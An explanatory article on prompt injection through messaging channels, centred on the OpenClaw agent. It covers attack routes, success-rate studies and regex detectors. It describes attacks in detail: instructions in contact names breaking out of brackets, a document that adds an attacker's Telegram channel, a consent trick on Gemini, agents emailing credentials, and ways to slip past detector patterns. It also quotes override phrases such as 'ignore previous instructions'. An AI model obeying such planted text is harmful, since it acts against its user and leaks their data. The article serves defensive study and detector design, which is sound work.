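# Prompt injection through messaging channels: heuristic detection and prompt boundary markers

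## What prompt injection is and why a chat agent is exposed to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. Someone without authority over the software writes text that reaches the model with the rest of its input, and the software acts on it as an instruction. Early cases were mostly embarrassing. In September 2022 a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that answered any post about remote work, and strangers soon got it to write nonsense and threats. An attack can do more harm when the target is an agent, a program that lets a model choose and carry out actions, such as sending a message or moving a file, towards a goal that a user has set. People now connect agents to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and email, where strangers write much of what arrives.

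The developer Simon Willison gave the problem its name. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) discusses examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to write something else, and GPT-3 followed it. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not listen to them, and got the same result.

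### One sequence for everything

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks represented as numbers. It repeatedly predicts the next token in a sequence and appends it. While the model works on a sequence of tokens, the developer's program stores a chat as a list of messages, each with a role that labels where it came from. The system role usually holds the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. The user role holds what the person typed, the assistant role holds the model's earlier replies, and agents commonly have a tool role for data that other programs return.

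Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a template flattens this list into a single token sequence before it reaches the model, and inserts control tokens that mark where each message begins and which role it has. The model learns these conventions in training. Two chat models that share the same base model can use different control tokens, and using the wrong ones drastically reduces performance. If a developer leaves out the tokens that open the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. A role label therefore strongly influences how the model continues the text, but it does not isolate one message from the next.

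The labels can also be coarse. In the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave, the user role covered input from end users and served as "a catch-all for data" that a developer wanted to supply. A forwarded email and the owner's request could therefore carry the same label. By the time an agent replies, its sequence may hold the system prompt, days of earlier conversation, the current request and several pages of tool results. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes all of this as a stream without boundaries.

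### From text to action

A model on its own only produces text. An agent adds a program that checks this text for tool calls, which are structured requests to do something, such as read a channel or send someone a message. Each call names a function and its arguments. The program runs the function, appends the result to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an ordinary reply.

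OpenClaw, an open-source, self-hosted agent platform, is a typical case. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its gateway, which receives messages from the channels and routes them into the agent's sessions, and a runtime that assembles the prompt and handles tool calls. OpenClaw also stores its sessions, so a sentence received on Monday can still influence what the agent does on Thursday, possibly in a different channel.

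Jin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent for a summary of recent conversations and a to-do list. The agent reads the Slack or WhatsApp messages and picks out what needs doing. In more advanced set-ups, it also does some of these tasks, such as scheduling meetings or sending follow-ups. This feature is hard to secure because a to-do list drawn from other people's messages is largely a list of their requests, and the agent is useful because it takes those requests seriously.

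Prompt injection can occur without causing harm. For example, a user asks an agent only to summarise the day's posts in a Slack channel. The model produces a tool call to read the channel, and the program appends the posts to the sequence. In one post, someone writes that the printer works again and that Thursday's meeting has moved to three o'clock, and then asks for a reminder to be set for Friday to water the office plants. The agent does its job if the model next outputs a summary that mentions the plants. But if the model outputs a tool call that creates the reminder, the agent has followed an instruction from someone with no authority over it, which is prompt injection.

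The colleague who wrote the post may have had no agent in mind. Hines and colleagues call it "accidental" injection when a model acts on text meant for human readers. They also observe that a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account is ordinary when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a third party. Because the words can be identical in both cases, any program that tries to recognise an injection from its wording alone will have trouble.

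### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker messages the agent. On a messaging channel, the attacker may need only a phone number or user name, unless the gateway blocks unknown senders. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in content the agent will read later, such as a web page, an attachment or a post in a shared channel.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They wrote that earlier research had assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications, all without direct access to the victim's session. When a user had Bing Chat open in the browser's sidebar, instructions on the current web page could steer it even if the page hid them from the user.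 Email was a more active route, since an attacker could send instructions straight to a chosen victim's assistant. An assistant that can also send email could spread the injected text to more victims, like a computer worm. The paper compares processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. It also notes that the attacks take little skill, since a few sentences of plain language are enough and the attacker needs no knowledge of the model's internals.

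Real attacks have been reported, though some accounts are hard to check. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point describes an attack on a firm, which he does not name, that used agents to read its security logs. Attackers wrote an instruction into a free-text field of their web requests, which was recorded in the logs, and the agent stopped recording traffic from the attackers' address.

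A gateway that accepts messages only from the owner blocks direct injection by strangers, but it does little against indirect injection, because the owner will ask the agent to read things that other people wrote. OpenClaw's documentation page *Prompt injection* acknowledges that even if only the owner can message the bot, any search result, email or pasted log it reads can carry an attacker's instructions.

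Jailbreaking is a different problem from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its own safety rules, for instance by wrapping a forbidden question in a fictional scenario. Willison (2024) wrote a post objecting to the confusion. As quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he says that prompt injection requires an application to join untrusted text to a trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters in the model itself. A jailbreak gives the user something the developer wanted to withhold, whereas prompt injection makes the agent act against its user.

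Usage is still inconsistent. Many researchers call it direct injection when a user overrides the developer's system prompt, which comes close to jailbreaking. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two standard catalogues of AI threats, OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. Pillar Security sells security products, but its complaint is fair, because a vendor can advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which of these attacks its product addresses. A detector that catches fictional scenarios may be useless against the sentence about the plants.

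### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a user name, into the middle of a command. A visitor who enters a quotation mark followed by their own command can then make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the user name separately, so the database treats the user name purely as a value, whatever characters it contains. The database's parser, which works out which parts of the input are commands, never interprets the visitor's text as one.

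In his first post, Willison hoped that language models could likewise take the instruction in one field and data in others. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that injections through the input field still worked. Four days after that post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added to the first post that parameterised prompts looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

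The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took the same position in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. He writes that inside a model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never be mitigated in the way that SQL injection was. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged user can trick into acting for them, and engineers can usually repair an ordinary one. For language models, he advises reducing the likelihood and the damage of an attack, and dropping the use case if the remaining risk is intolerable.

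His phrase about the next token slightly overstates the case, because control tokens do carry information about where text came from, and developers train models to use it. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. In training, OpenAI rewards models for following the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. This helps, but a model OpenAI trained specifically for this purpose still fell short of a perfect score on eleven of the twelve robustness tests for which OpenAI lists results. Unlike a parser built to separate commands from data every time, a trained model does so at some rate that a defender has to measure.

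### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the injected instruction:

ASR = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks

The formula is simple, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a success and what counts as an attempt. Hines and colleagues made success easy to verify by generating 1,000 documents, each with an injected instruction to answer with a single keyword, and counting how often the model did so. This measures whether a model follows planted text, but gives little evidence of whether an agent would take a harmful action.

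Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, came closer to testing a working agent. They built simulated workplaces with tools, including a Slack workspace, and planted injections in the data. The Slack workspace has 21 user tasks and 5 attacker goals, such as sending a phishing link to a colleague. Pairing every task with every goal gives 105 test cases. After each run, a program checks the state of the workspace to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. They avoided using a second language model as the judge because a good injection might hijack it too.

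A low ASR can also make a weak agent look secure. In those 2024 tests, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because the weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. AgentDojo therefore includes a baseline, described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), that runs the attacker's task alone as an ordinary user request to check whether the agent can do it.

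*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger and more recent figures from a public competition. The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2 per cent. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's response before choosing which attacks to submit for judging, and they submitted 67,634. As a share of submissions, the overall success rate is nearly 13 per cent.

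Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn, because participants knew the conversation and the exact target action in advance. A stranger on Slack would know neither. But in most scenarios an attack counted as a success only if the agent's reply also hid it from the user, so some injections that did visible damage were recorded as failures.

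An ASR per attempt can also understate the chance that a determined attacker eventually succeeds, since sending another message takes almost no effort. If attempts succeeded independently at 0.5 per cent each, 200 of them would give the attacker a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a trick that works on one agent may fail on another, but a small percentage on an open channel is still less reassuring than it appears.

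Two lightweight defences are meant to lower this rate. A heuristic detector checks incoming text for signs of an injection and raises an alarm, which may be false. A boundary marker is text placed before and after the untrusted content to show the model where that content begins and ends, in the hope that the model will treat it as material to work on and not as instructions to follow.

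## Tracing how a message reaches the model

Before building a detector or adding boundary markers, a developer needs to know every route by which other people's text enters the prompt, because a detector can scan only the text that passes through it and markers can enclose only the text that the program is written to treat as untrusted. The OpenClaw agent is a convenient example to trace because its code and documentation are public and researchers have attacked it at most of the points a message passes through.

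*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories (published notices of flaws) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. About a quarter, 119, concern the point where messages from chat services come in. Only 11 concern the context window, which is all the text the model works on when it produces a reply. These counts reflect where people looked for flaws and don't show how often attackers used them.

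### From the chat service to the gateway

The gateway has a separate adapter for each chat service. Suppose a stranger writes to an agent on Telegram. The Telegram adapter picks up the message, either by fetching new messages at intervals or by receiving a webhook, a web request that Telegram sends when a message arrives. The adapter then checks the sender, identifies the conversation the message belongs to and puts the message in a queue for the agent.

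Anyone who learns a webhook's web address can send requests to it, so services sign their requests with a secret key, and the adapter can verify the signature. Ten advisories concern adapters that accepted requests without verifying them, often because of an exception for traffic that arrives through a proxy. In the adapter for Twilio, a telephone and text-message service, the exception was an option that the documentation called "less secure". An attacker who forges a request can name any sender, and so can also get past the sender check that comes next. A valid signature only proves that the message came through the service.

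### Checking the sender

OpenClaw has four policies for direct messages. Under the default, pairing, an unknown sender receives a short code, and the bot ignores the message until the owner approves the code on the command line. Codes expire after an hour, and each channel holds at most three pending requests. The owner can instead accept direct messages only from a fixed list of senders (an allowlist), accept them from everyone, or turn them off. For group messages, the gateway first checks whether the group and sender are allowed, then whether the message mentions the bot.

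OpenClaw's current *Security* documentation page says that most chat channels use pairing by default and that groups need to be on an allowlist, usually with a mention as well. A few workspace channels accept any member of the workspace by default, so a developer has to look up the default for each channel.

All of these policies compare an identifier with a list, so they are only as reliable as the identifier. Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change. OpenClaw's adapter accepted a match on either, so if the owner had allowed "alice", anyone could rename themselves alice and get through. The Telegram adapter similarly matched on usernames, which people can give up and others can then claim. Suwansathit and colleagues count 13 advisories of this kind. The Telegram developers had intended username matching to work this way. Their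 code included an automated test confirming that a username match let a sender through, and the fix reversed the test's expected result.

According to The Hacker News, an analysis published by InfoSec Write-ups used search rules based on OpenClaw's old advisories to find five more cases of the same mistake, in the Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams extensions. OpenClaw has patched them. Suwansathit and colleagues blame the architecture, because each adapter had its own rule for identifying a person. They recommend one shared function that accepts only permanent IDs.

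Permission to message an agent is also separate from permission to command it. OpenClaw allows only authorised senders to use slash commands, which are short typed commands that control the program directly. An advisory listed by GitLab describes a version in which opening Slack direct messages to everyone also let everyone use these commands. Attackers can also get past a check that works correctly. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* includes attackers who intercept a pairing code, for example by looking over someone's shoulder, and attackers who spoof a permitted phone number.

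### Choosing a session

Next, the gateway assigns the message to a session, the stored conversation that the model will see, using a session key built from the agent, the channel and the other party. According to OpenClaw's May 2026 security guide, all direct messages went into one main session by default, so that the owner could continue a conversation from another device. The local set-up program instead gave each sender a separate session, unless the owner had already chosen another setting.

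In a shared session, a message from one approved person is still in the history when the owner next asks for something. Separate sessions prevent this, but they don't limit what each person can get the agent to do. The guide describes session keys as "routing selectors, not authorization tokens". If five colleagues can message the same agent, all five can steer the same tools, including any that can access the owner's files.

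### Assembling the prompt

The runtime now builds the model's input from standing instruction files, installed skills (folders of instructions that extend what the agent can do), the session's history and the new message. It can also add context, such as the message the sender is replying to, earlier posts in the thread and details of a forwarded message.

OpenClaw controls who may trigger the agent separately from what the agent may see. The allowlists control only who may trigger it. By default, the runtime keeps quoted and historical text regardless of who wrote it, so the words of a stranger who can't trigger the agent still reach the prompt when an approved group member quotes them in a message to the bot. The owner can set `contextVisibility` to admit supplementary text only from people on the allowlist, with or without an exception for one explicitly quoted reply. OpenClaw treats reports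 that the model can see text from people outside the allowlist as suggestions for hardening, not vulnerabilities, unless they show that the text got past another control.

The role label can also hide the difference between people. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) inspected the code of OpenClaw version 2026.3.24. The runtime gave group members' messages the same user role as the owner's requests, while text returned by tools had its own role. The gateway distinguished other people's posts from the owner's, but the role label no longer showed the difference.

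The runtime adds boundary markers to some content, including web pages, and strips imitation control tokens from it. Different versions treat different content this way, and one of the attacks described below depended on a gap in this treatment.

### From the model to the tool call

Once the prompt is complete, whether an injected instruction has any effect depends mainly on the model. OpenClaw's threat model mentions pattern detection at this stage, but the detection doesn't block anything.

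If the model outputs a tool call, ordinary code checks whether this agent may use the tool and whether the owner has to approve the command. According to the May 2026 guide, a personal assistant by default ran commands on the host computer without asking for approval. The threat model's diagram labels a Docker sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, as the default, but the guide says the owner has to turn sandboxing on. A developer should check the running configuration rather than rely on either page.

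These checks apply to the action and can't identify which sentence in the prompt led to it. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that after a successful injection, the policy code receives what looks like a legitimate tool call. If the owner has allowed the agent to send email, the policy provides no grounds for blocking an email that a stranger asked for.

### Why approving a sender does not approve the content

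Pairing shows that the owner is willing to accept messages from an account, but it doesn't identify who wrote the text in those messages. A colleague may, in good faith, forward a customer's message, attach a supplier's invoice or paste in an error log. In every case, the gateway records the colleague as the sender, although someone else wrote the text. The same is true of the owner, who probably shares the most material with the agent.

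Untrusted content can therefore enter in at least five ways:

- in the body of a stranger's message, where a channel is open to everyone
- in text that a trusted person forwards, quotes or pastes
- in names and other metadata, such as contact names, location labels, file names and channel descriptions
- in attachments, and in web pages that the agent opens from a link
- in phone notifications, if the assistant can read them.

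An agent that reads email is hard to shield from strangers' messages, because a useful inbox has to accept mail from new senders. The Hacker News reports a test in which the security company Varonis gave an OpenClaw agent a mailbox of invented business data. A message from an outside Gmail address, written as if by a team leader called Dan, asked for access credentials during a supposed emergency. The agent sent them, and it also sent a list of 247 invented customers in response to a routine-sounding request. It had been instructed to verify senders first, but both models that Varonis tried complied with these deceptive requests. The messages contained no hidden text or broken formatting, so a filter looking for strange wording would have found little to flag.

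Attackers can also hide instructions in attachments. The Cloud Security Alliance's analysis of OpenClaw lists image metadata and the internal structure of documents among the possible hiding places. A program that extracts text from such a file may send the model words that the person who shared the file never saw.

### Instructions in a contact name

*Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, from the security company Imperva, gives the clearest demonstration of the metadata route. The researcher Yohann Sillam tried to get an OpenClaw agent, using a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to download a script from a server he controlled and run it. The script only created an empty file, which proved that it had run.

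He first hid the instruction at the bottom of an image, in a colour very close to the background. The model didn't follow it. He then put much the same instruction into three other kinds of object that people share in chats, and all three attacks worked:

- a contact, where he used the name field
- a vCard, a standard file format for contact details, where he used the full-name field
- a location, where he used the text label that WhatsApp sends with the latitude and longitude.

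In the contact attack, an attacker sends the victim a contact and gives them a reason to ask their assistant about it, perhaps to look up the person's business. The phone shows only the beginning of a long name, so the victim sees nothing odd. The victim then shares the contact with the assistant. The gateway identifies the owner as the sender, so the message passes every sender check.

The fault was in serialisation, which turns a structured object into plain text. A contact reaches the gateway with its name and number in separate fields. OpenClaw joined them into a line of the form `<contact: NAME, NUMBER>` and put this line into the prompt with the rest of the message. A contact name can itself contain angle brackets, so a name with a closing bracket appears to end the contact early, and whatever follows the bracket looks like something the user typed. At the time, OpenClaw placed boundary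 markers around web pages but not around these objects.

The closing bracket works like the quotation mark in SQL injection. The name was a separate field until the gateway pasted the fields together. Developers can fix this part of the problem in ordinary code. OpenClaw did so in version 2026.4.23, which moves contact names, vCard fields and location labels out of the message body and into a structured block of untrusted metadata. An attacker should no longer be able to make a name look like the user's sentence just by adding a bracket. But the name still reaches the model, which may follow an instruction in it.

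Imperva's explanation is that developers have trained models against text hidden in images because that attack is so often reported, while unusual objects are less familiar. This is plausible, but the tests can't confirm it because the contact and vCard attacks used an unusual object and also broke out of the format around it. Either could explain why they worked. Testing an instruction in an ordinary contact name without the bracket would have helped separate the two.

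The tests have other limits. Imperva, which sells security products, used one model and doesn't say how many times it tried each attack, so its results show that the attacks were possible but not how often they succeed. It doesn't report retrying them on the fixed version. It also says that other assistants flatten objects in similar ways but doesn't name them. The evidence for the fault itself is stronger, because it comes from captured traffic between OpenClaw and the model provider, and OpenClaw changed its code in response.

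### Metadata in more privileged places

Names and labels can also end up in the system prompt, which is worse than having them in a user's message. Suwansathit and colleagues describe an advisory about OpenClaw adding metadata from a Slack channel to the system prompt. Such metadata includes the channel's topic, which ordinary members can edit in many workspaces. Someone who could edit the metadata could therefore write in the system prompt, which should be the hardest part of the prompt to reach because models learn to rank it above other text.

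Three related advisories involve other kinds of text. OpenClaw copied log headers into the context word for word, displayed the names of linked resources as if they were the agent's memory, and included parts of file paths in its description of the workspace. In each case, developers had treated the text as information for display and had not considered what would happen if it read like an instruction. A sender check would not have helped in any of these cases, because text such as a folder name has no sender to check.

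### A document that adds a new trusted sender

The checks at the gateway also depend on an attacker being unable to change the gateway's settings. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes an attack that changes them. In the scenario, an employee runs OpenClaw with GPT-5.2 on a work computer, talks to it through the company's Slack and connects it to Google Workspace so that it can read email, calendars and documents. The attacker plants an instruction deep in a document that begins with ordinary business text. When a task involves this document, the agent follows the instruction and adds a new chat channel to its own configuration.

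The new channel is a Telegram bot that the attacker has already set up, and the injected text also adds the attacker's account to the allowlist. From then on, the attacker can message the agent directly and pass the sender check. Zenity used this access to copy and delete files. It then had the agent create a scheduled task that ran every two minutes and rewrote the file describing the agent's identity, so the attacker's instructions would return even if the owner removed the Telegram channel.

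Zenity, another security company, withheld the text of the injection and gave no success rate, so the attack is hard to assess independently. But a later advisory supports the idea that OpenClaw's configuration was too easy for an agent to change. According to the vulnerability database OSV, the tool for changing settings relied on a hand-written list of protected settings, which didn't keep up as new ones were added. Version 2026.4.23 instead lets the agent change only settings on a short approved list. This should stop an agent from adding a channel through that tool, but an agent that can run commands on the host may still be able to edit the configuration file directly.

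### Notifications on a phone

A phone assistant may have no gateway of the kind described so far. Google's Gemini can read out a user's notifications on Android, and any app that displays messages can create a notification. In SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Or Yair shows that an attacker could inject instructions by sending the victim a message through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, SMS or several other services. The attack took effect when the victim asked Gemini to check their notifications, which put the attacker's words in the same context as messages from the victim's friends and colleagues.

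Yair got Gemini to announce a false message and attribute it to a real contact. He didn't need to know any of the victim's contacts, because he could instruct Gemini in the injected text to use the first real name in the queue. A driver who hears that their manager has asked for a file has little reason to doubt it.

Getting Gemini to use tools was harder, because Google had added protections after earlier work by the same team. A planted instruction to open the user's smart windows when they next said "yes" failed every time. From further trials, Yair inferred that a check compared the user's answer with Gemini's last output to see whether the answer made sense as permission. He then got Gemini to ask for permission in a form the user would miss, either in a foreign language or as link text, which the voice assistant didn't read aloud. Gemini then asked a harmless question in English. The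 user answered "yes" to that question, and the check accepted the answer as consent to open the windows. The same method made Gemini join a Zoom call with video, save false information to its long-term memory and schedule a daily reading of the user's messages.

The final "yes" came from the user, so a record of who said what would have shown a valid approval without revealing that the attacker wrote the question. Yair reported the attack in August 2025, and in November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, a kind of detector, had stopped the scenarios he described. The Hacker News (2026) also reports that Google has patched the problem. SafeBreach's account describes demonstrations but gives no success rate for the working attacks.

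### Success rates by entry point

Most of these cases prove that a route exists without measuring how often it works. *LivePI* provides some numbers. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a rented server with real but controlled accounts for WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail, along with a web browser, local files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They tested five models on the same 169 attacks. Each attack had one of five goals:

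- find wallet files and email what it finds to an outsider
- switch off the firewall and security updates
- download and run an untrusted script
- forward a summary of private email
- transfer cryptocurrency.

In the three group chats, the attacker mentioned the agent and asked for the action. This gave 15 cases, one for each combination of service and goal. The researchers also put instructions in email, local documents and a tutorial on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing text and code. They disguised these instructions in ten ways, such as placing them last in a checklist or inventing a record of approvals, and each of the three sources had 50 cases. The last four cases involved a software package with harmful code that ran when the agent imported it.

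An attack counted as successful if the planted content influenced the agent and the attacker achieved their goal. GPT-5.3 judged the records, and the researchers also checked for real effects, such as a sent email or a changed firewall setting.

| Entry point | Cases per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
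| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code packages | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GitHub Gist | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The overall failure rates depend heavily on how many cases each entry point contributed. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures, 15 were in group chats. Without the group chats, its failure rate falls from 10.7 per cent to about 2 per cent (3 of 154), while Gemini 3.1 Pro's falls only from 29.6 to about 23 per cent. If the benchmark had included more chat messages, all five models would have had higher failure rates, and the differences between them would have been smaller.

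A group member who addresses the agent by name is injecting directly, although Zhao and colleagues describe all of their attacks as indirect. The attackers had never paired with the bot and couldn't message it privately, but the group policy was "open", so anyone in the group could give it a task. Zhao and colleagues call this the default in the version they tested. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, an allowlist restricts group access. The 100 per cent result therefore shows what can happen when the sender check lets everyone through, and an owner could recreate the same conditions by opening a group to all its members.

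They regard the shared user role as one of the main causes. The results fit that explanation, but the group-chat attacks differed from the others in more than the role. The group-chat attacker addressed the agent openly, whereas in the email and document cases a disguised instruction had to compete with a task from the user. Running the same message twice with only the role label changed would show how much the label matters.

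The wording of the user's request may also matter. In the local-document cases, the user asked the agent to complete the items on a to-do list in order, and the attacker had added an item. An agent that completed the whole list was, in a sense, following the user's request. But in the Gist cases the user also asked the agent to follow written steps, and four of the five models never carried out the attacker's steps. Each model apparently ran each case once, so small differences between the percentages mean little, and four package cases are too few to give a precise rate. In the package cases, the harmful code ran without the model having to obey any text, so a text detector or a marker would not have stopped it.

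Zhao and colleagues also tried a defence that combined a pattern filter on the input with rules that allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it for human review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack succeeded. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, the defence sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. They wrote seven of the rules to protect resources in their test environment, such as wallet credentials, and they don't claim that the result would hold for other attacks. They also don't report how much the filter achieved without the rules.

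### Drawing the map for another agent

Other agents have different adapters and defaults, so a developer has to trace the path again for each one. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security and found that many of the reported problems arose where one part of the system passed data to another. They didn't confirm that every report described an exploitable flaw, but those handovers are a sensible place to start tracing.

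1. List every field that can reach the prompt, including names, labels, file names, quoted messages and log entries. Beside each one, write down who can edit it.
2. For each channel, find out whether the gateway verifies that requests come from the service, which identifier the sender check uses and whether a user can change that identifier.
3. Put a harmless, unique word into each field and look for it in the request that goes to the model provider. Note its role, its position and whether there is a boundary marker around it.
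4. Repeat the test with brackets, quotation marks and line breaks in the field, and check that the text still stays inside it.
5. Find out where the word remains afterwards. It may be in a session that other people share, in long-term memory or in a file that the agent loads every time.
6. List the tools available in each of those sessions and note which ones run without approval. Check whether the agent can add a channel, change an allowlist or edit its own instructions.
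7. Trace the path again after every update that changes an adapter, and whenever someone connects a new channel.

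## Writing a pattern detector and grading its alarms by severity

Once developers have traced every route into the prompt, they can scan the text at each one. The simplest scanner is a rule-based detector, which compares each message with handwritten patterns. Unlike a trained classifier, it needs no training examples, and its author can see exactly which rule caused an alarm. The detector first normalises the text so that disguised letters don't prevent a match, then looks for the patterns. If it finds any, it grades the alarm by severity and selects a response, such as logging the alarm or blocking the message.

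### Matching patterns

Steinberger's *fix(security): prevent prompt injection via external hooks* added twelve detection patterns to OpenClaw as part of a change to how it handles incoming email and webhooks. Before the change, the text of an email reached the agent as if it were a trusted prompt. Three of the patterns look for phrases that dismiss earlier instructions. Three look for claims to a new role or higher authority, such as "new instructions:" or "system override". Four look for commands or for requests to delete everything, and two look for text that imitates chat role labels.

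Each pattern is a regular expression, which is a compact description of a set of strings. The first one is:

`ignore\s+(all\s+)?(previous|prior|above)\s+(instructions?|prompts?)`

Here `\s+` stands for one or more spaces or line breaks, a question mark makes the item before it optional, and a vertical bar separates alternatives. OpenClaw ignores capitalization, so the pattern matches both "ignore previous instructions" and "Ignore all prior prompts".

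Adding one word to an injection phrase can be enough to avoid the first pattern. Mint Security's *When AI Agents Browse Unprotected*, an audit of OpenClaw, illustrates an attack with an invented post that contains the phrase "ignore your previous instructions" and a command to send out stored credentials. The word "your" prevents the first pattern from matching, and the other eleven don't match the rest of the post. The equivalent patterns in two other agent programs, gloamy and Zeph, have the same gap, as does a sample pattern in Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails*.

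A looser pattern that allows up to three words of any kind between "ignore" and "instructions" would catch this version, but it would also flag a colleague who advises everyone to ignore the assembly instructions. Projects differ in how strict they make their patterns. OpenClaw's pattern for a new role requires "a" or "an" after "you are now", so it lets through the notice "you are now connected to the guest network". The pattern in Microsoft's *Prompt Injection Detection & Input Security*, a tutorial for its agent security toolkit, has no such requirement and flags the notice. Cloudera's sample keyword list blocks it outright. zeptoclaw, another agent program, flags the word "disregard" by itself, which people also use when they have sent the wrong attachment.

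OpenClaw's patterns also cover few of the requests that its documentation warns about. The documentation lists four example sentences as red flags: one tells the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says, one to ignore its system prompt or safety rules, one to reveal hidden instructions, and one to paste the contents of its logs. The original twelve patterns match only the second, and only because it contains the words "system prompt". The same pattern matches any ordinary message that mentions a system prompt or an operating system command.

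The module returns a list of the patterns that matched, without grading them by severity. OpenClaw logs a warning with the session, the number of matches and up to three of the patterns. The message then goes to the model, normally inside boundary markers. Steinberger's automated tests check a handful of attack phrases and two harmless messages, which is enough to confirm that the code runs but not to estimate how often it is wrong.

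The original code ran the scan only in sessions that an email or a webhook had started, so a Telegram message wouldn't have triggered even a log entry. Mint Security found that in version 2026.2.9 the patterns were still used only for monitoring and weren't applied to text an agent fetched with a shell command. Even so, *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, a page of OpenClaw's threat model, lists pattern detection among the current mitigations for direct injection through channel messages. Later versions may scan more, which an owner can check by sending a harmless message with a trigger phrase through each channel and looking for the warning in the log.

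### Normalising the text

Unicode assigns a number to every character, and patterns compare these numbers rather than the characters' appearance. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look the same but have different numbers. A zero-width space has a number but takes up no room on the screen. If an attacker puts one in the middle of "ignore", a person still reads the word normally and a model can often still recognize it, but the pattern no longer matches.

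Normalisation reverses such disguises before the comparison:

1. Apply one of Unicode's compatibility forms (NFKC or NFKD), which turns full-width letters and similar variants into ordinary ones.
2. Remove invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces and soft hyphens.
3. Replace look-alike letters using a separate table, because the compatibility forms leave a Cyrillic "а" unchanged.
4. Convert everything to lower case and reduce each run of spaces to one.

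Microsoft documents most of these steps for ConversationGuardian, a component that monitors messages between agents. ConversationGuardian also removes accents and converts digits that stand in for letters, so "byp4ss" becomes "bypass". The tutorial doesn't describe any of these steps for PromptInjectionDetector, the component that scans incoming messages, so a developer should test it with a disguised phrase before assuming it can detect one.

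OpenSkyNet's *external-content.ts* has a similar gap that is easier to confirm. OpenSkyNet is derived from OpenClaw, and its copy of the module has fourteen patterns, two more than the original, both for imitation system labels. The module also has a function that removes six kinds of invisible character and converts full-width letters and 28 kinds of look-alike angle bracket, but calls it only when searching for forged boundary markers. The fourteen patterns run on the raw text, so a single zero-width space, which the function would remove, still hides a trigger phrase from them.

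The detector should normalise a copy of the message and keep the original unchanged. Removing zero-width joiners breaks some emoji, removing other invisible characters can corrupt Persian and Hindi spelling, and replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones makes Russian unreadable. Removing characters also shifts the position of everything after them, so the program needs a record of which original position each normalised character came from if it later has to cut a matched phrase out of the original.

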